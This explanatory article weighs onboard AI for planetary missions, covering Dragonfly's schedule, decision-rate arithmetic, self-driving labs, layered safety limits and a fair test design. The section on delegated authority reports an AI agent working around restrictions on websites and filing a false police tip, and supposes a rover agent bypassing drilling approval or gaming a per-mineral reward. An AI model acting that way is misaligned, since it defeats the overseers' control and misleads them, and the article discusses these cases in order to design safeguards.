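Titan is farther from Earth than Europa is, but Dragonfly has time to wait. A day on Titan lasts about 16 Earth days, and the planned mission lasts 74 Titan days, or 3.2 years, according to Aerospace America. The aircraft will fly about once every one or two Titan days, according to Wright, Vaughan and colleagues' *EDL Concept of Operations for the Dragonfly Rotorcraft Mission to Titan* (2026). It will therefore make roughly 37 to 74 flights. Dragonfly will use about half its battery's charge during the day and recharge at night, according to Johns Hopkins APL's *Oak Ridge Partners Get a Powerful Preview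 from Dragonfly Mission Architect* (2022).

Onboard science software would not make Dragonfly's battery recharge faster. Daylight on Titan lasts about eight Earth days, so even one exchange with Earth per day would let the team change the plan about eight times before nightfall. Saturn has no relay orbiter, so Dragonfly will communicate directly with Earth, and the low data rate may be a better reason for onboard science software than the signal delay.

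In flight, however, Dragonfly must react within moments. During its first descent, a laser scanner and cameras will map hazards, and the flight software will pick a safe place to land. NASA therefore plans to automate such urgent decisions and leave scientists time to make those that can wait.

Some events are too brief for people on Earth to respond. *Planetary Exploration 3.0* (Ono, Selva and colleagues, 2026) describes a spacecraft that would fly through a plume erupting from Neptune's moon Triton. The spacecraft's cameras could locate the plume precisely enough only when the spacecraft was close, and by then Earth would have no time to send a new course.

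### Decisions in a 20-day mission

Suppose a Europa lander works for 20 days, or 480 hours, and each result determines the next measurement. The number of decisions is

decisions = 480 / (measuring time + waiting time + deciding time)

The table uses invented times, except for a signal time typical of Jupiter's distance.

| Hours per decision | People on Earth | AI on Earth | AI on the lander |
|---|---|---|---|
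| Making the measurement | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Waiting for a chance to communicate | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Signal to Earth and back | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Interpreting, deciding and checking | 10.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 24 | 14.5 | 9 |
| Decisions in 20 days | 20 | 33 | 53 |

In this example, AI on Earth adds 13 decisions and moving it to the lander adds another 20. Most of the time saved comes from faster decisions and not waiting for contact. The light delay itself adds little time.

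The battery could reduce the AI's advantage in number of decisions. If it held enough energy for only 30 measurements, AI on the lander could make no more than 30 decisions, and running the model would use some of that energy and reduce the number further. A science team may also learn more from 20 good decisions than the AI would from 53 poor ones.

### The case for expecting machines to catch up

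AI has recently solved major mathematical problems that experts had failed to solve for generations, so optimists have some reason to think it could also learn to reason about geology.

AI also runs experiments. Wang and colleagues describe Adam, a "robot scientist" that tested its own hypotheses about yeast. People then confirmed its conclusions by hand. In another laboratory, a mobile robot carried out 688 experiments in eight days and found a catalyst mixture six times as active as the initial ones. Researchers had chosen the range of mixtures it explored.

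In A-Lab, a self-driving laboratory, software chooses experiments and machines carry them out. The lab made 36 of 57 target materials in 17 days, learning from 353 experiments which ingredients to try next. People still cleaned the equipment, restocked it and dealt with faults. They later made two more of the targets by grinding the samples again and heating them to a higher temperature. A-Lab's equipment could grind and heat samples, but its software did not include this treatment as an option.

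Long travel times give mission planners another reason to want onboard science. NASA has sent 22 missions to Mars, each building on what earlier ones found. Ono and colleagues argue that repeating this process would take centuries at Saturn's moons, which take about ten years to reach. They propose sending a single spacecraft to explore a new world, form hypotheses there and test them itself. In one of their concepts, the spacecraft would land on Saturn's moon Enceladus about 13 years after launch, spend a year and a half on the surface and then descend into the ocean.

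This argument shows why such a machine would be valuable, but not whether anyone can build one. Ono and colleagues point out that people on Earth still check whether Perseverance's arm might hit something and work out how to free rovers from sand. In 2005, Opportunity spent 39 sols stuck in a ripple while people planned how to free it.

### Checking a proof and checking a rock

Machines have succeeded in mathematics partly because a computer can check proofs and pick out one good one among a thousand bad ones. No program can do the same for proposed histories of a Martian rock. A plausible account can easily be wrong, as SelenoVLM's fluent but inaccurate ages for lunar lava show.

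Self-driving laboratories are a closer comparison because they have to interpret physical evidence. A correction to A-Lab's published results revised some identifications of its materials and some claims that they were new. When another robotic laboratory made an unexpected product, people had to run more tests to identify it. These laboratories had fresh supplies and could repeat experiments, but a rover studying a unique rock may not be able to.

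Like an AI, a human science team has no automatic way to check its interpretations. When Apollo 17's crew found orange soil, geologists in Houston suspected rust, but laboratory work later proved them wrong. Scientists correct such mistakes by collecting more evidence and challenging one another, and they could do the same with an AI's interpretation if the spacecraft returned the data behind it. The lack of such a check is therefore a reason to measure how often both people and machines are wrong rather than assume that people are right.

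Human teams have an advantage in finding mistakes because their members have different training. A mineralogist and a specialist in river sediment may notice different problems. Ten copies of one AI model are likely to share the same blind spots, so their agreement is weaker evidence that a conclusion is right. Using several models might help, but companies train many of them on similar material.

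Ono and colleagues set a stricter standard, arguing that onboard AI should detect when it is wrong and give verifiable proof of what it reports. This is sensible for facts such as where the laser pointed, but most of what human geologists conclude about the history of an ancient rock would not meet that standard either. An onboard system could more usefully report its competing explanations, the evidence for each and the measurement most likely to distinguish between them.

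A second objection is that rovers have examined only a few places on other worlds, so AI has little field data to learn from. Human geologists also learn mainly on Earth and apply that knowledge elsewhere, but they can recognise when a site does not fit the usual pattern. The best models often failed to do this in HyGeoBench.

The third objection is that a mistake could ruin hardware that nobody can replace. Recovering from a failure can take a lot of work. The feed mechanism on Curiosity's drill failed, and the rover did not collect another sample until 521 sols after the first stall, when people had worked out how to drill by pushing with the arm. Engineers also used the arm on NASA's InSight lander to help a heat probe dig, but the probe never reached its intended depth.

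An AI can choose which rock to study without controlling the motors, so a bad scientific choice need not endanger the rover. But that choice can still use up the last sample tube on the wrong rock, even if the command is safe and correctly executed. Waiting for human approval before each step is also risky, since a Europa lander might run out of power before examining its best samples.

### Limits on delegated authority

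Flight software usually places a new autonomous program inside limits that the program cannot change. Checks on AEGIS, for example, prevent its laser from damaging the rover. OPS-SAT, a European satellite that operated until 2024, let researchers try experimental software in orbit while the satellite's main system monitored it and could retake control at any time. Deng and colleagues assume that an onboard language model would work under the same kind of supervision.

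An onboard science agent built this way might work as follows:

1. **Propose.** The agent chooses from a list of actions that engineers have already tested, such as "take a spectrum of target 4". It cannot write its own motor commands.
2. **Check.** Separate software compares the action with the flight rules and the limits on energy, time and movement.
3. **Hold.** If the action would use up a sample or a tube, the software waits for permission from Earth.
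4. **Act.** Ordinary control software carries out the action and can stop it.
5. **Confirm.** Cameras and other sensors establish what actually happened.
6. **Fall back.** If a check fails, the spacecraft follows a simple plan that people have prepared.

The fifth step matters because a command can be completed without achieving its purpose. On Perseverance's first attempt to collect a core, the drill worked but the rock crumbled to powder. An agent that relied on the command record would have wrongly counted the sample as collected.

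Experience with AI agents on Earth is a reason to enforce limits with separate software. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. In most cases, it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

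A rover agent with a short list of actions would have far fewer ways round a restriction than there were on the websites, but one with wider authority might cause similar problems. For example, if its instructions forbid drilling without approval but it can send commands directly to the arm, it might treat the missing approval as an obstacle to its scientific goal and find another way to start the drill. A separate lock on the drill would make drilling impossible without a code from Earth, even if the agent disregarded its instructions.

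The incidents also show that people may be slow to notice a problem. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website in July 2026, and that it took two months to detect and report it. A distant spacecraft sends only part of its data to Earth, so a log of the agent's actions would need a guaranteed share of the transmission.

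Restricting an agent's actions cannot prevent every misuse of the ones it is allowed. If people reward an agent for each mineral it identifies, it might measure easy rocks repeatedly and ignore a difficult one that matters more. Xu and colleagues warn that a single score combines different kinds of failure. A badly performed measurement and a badly chosen one both lower it, so people cannot tell from the score which problem to fix. Limits on repeated measurements could help, but people would have to check whether the agent was still answering the intended question.

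Approval standards lag behind the technology. Europe's handbook on machine learning for space engineering covers "safety cages", which keep a learned program within set limits, but Deng and colleagues report that it does not yet cover large language models.

### Mission plans and dates

The next missions will give machines only part of the science team's work. At first, MOMA's software will only advise scientists on Earth, and Dragonfly will fly and land itself while scientists direct its research. No space agency has announced a date for replacing a surface mission's science team with machines.

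Processor development gives a rough idea of when a capable onboard system could first operate in the outer Solar System. As a hypothetical example, if the new NASA chip qualified in 2027 and a mission using it launched in 2035, a ten-year journey would bring it to a moon of Saturn in 2045. Even rapid progress in AI could not shorten that journey. AI on Earth could start advising the teams of existing rovers much sooner.

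### A fair test

A fair test would give an AI team and a human team the same site, data, time and resources, then compare their conclusions with the known geology. No published trial has done this. Zoë's trials came close in some ways, but the same scientists took part in every scenario.

The test site should be on Earth, so that geologists can check the answers. Neither team should know where it is, and the detailed survey should stay unpublished until the test ends, because a model might otherwise have learned the answer in training. Researchers could take thousands of images and spectra beforehand and release each one when a team requests it. Teams that made the same choices would then receive the same data, but they could request only measurements that researchers had already taken.

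Using four teams would separate the value of better judgement from the value of speed.

| Team | Delay between decisions | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Human scientists | One command cycle | Sets the standard |
| AI on Earth | One command cycle | Compares AI's judgement with people's |
| AI onboard | None | Measures the benefit of removing the delay |
| Fixed rules onboard | None | Shows whether AI does better than a simple program |

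Each team would have the same total time, energy and number of samples. The onboard AI would also have to run on a computer suitable for spaceflight. Wang and colleagues recommend counting all the expert help a system receives, including setup and repairs. Otherwise, an "autonomous" team might succeed because people corrected it.

The test should include some failures, such as a laser shot that hits soil or a spectrometer that gives false readings. Wang and colleagues point out that stopping, preserving a sample or asking for help can be the right response. They also recommend that independent assessors judge the results without knowing which system produced them.

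Teams should state how confident they are in each explanation. The Brier score measures this by adding the squared differences between a team's probabilities and the truth, so a lower score is better. Suppose a rock formed in a lake. A team that gave a lake 60%, hot water 30% and soil 10% would score

(0.6 − 1)² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.26

A team that gave hot water 90% and the other two 5% each would score 1.72, a heavy penalty for being confident and wrong.

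A team could also look accurate by avoiding hard questions. If one team answers 8 of 20 questions and gets 7 right, 88% of its answers are correct. If another answers 18 and gets 14 right, 78% of its answers are correct, although it got twice as many right. The assessors should therefore report both the share of each team's answers that were correct and the share of all questions that it answered correctly.

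Testing at one site would not be enough, especially if it resembled places in the AI's training data. Even ten sites would leave a lot of doubt about rare, serious mistakes. If a team has a probability p of making a serious mistake at each site, its chance of making none at n independent sites is (1 − p)ⁿ, so a team with a true rate of 26% would still have about a 5% chance of getting through ten sites without one. Thirty sites without a serious mistake would suggest a rate below about 10%, which may still be too high for a machine deciding how to use the last sample tube.
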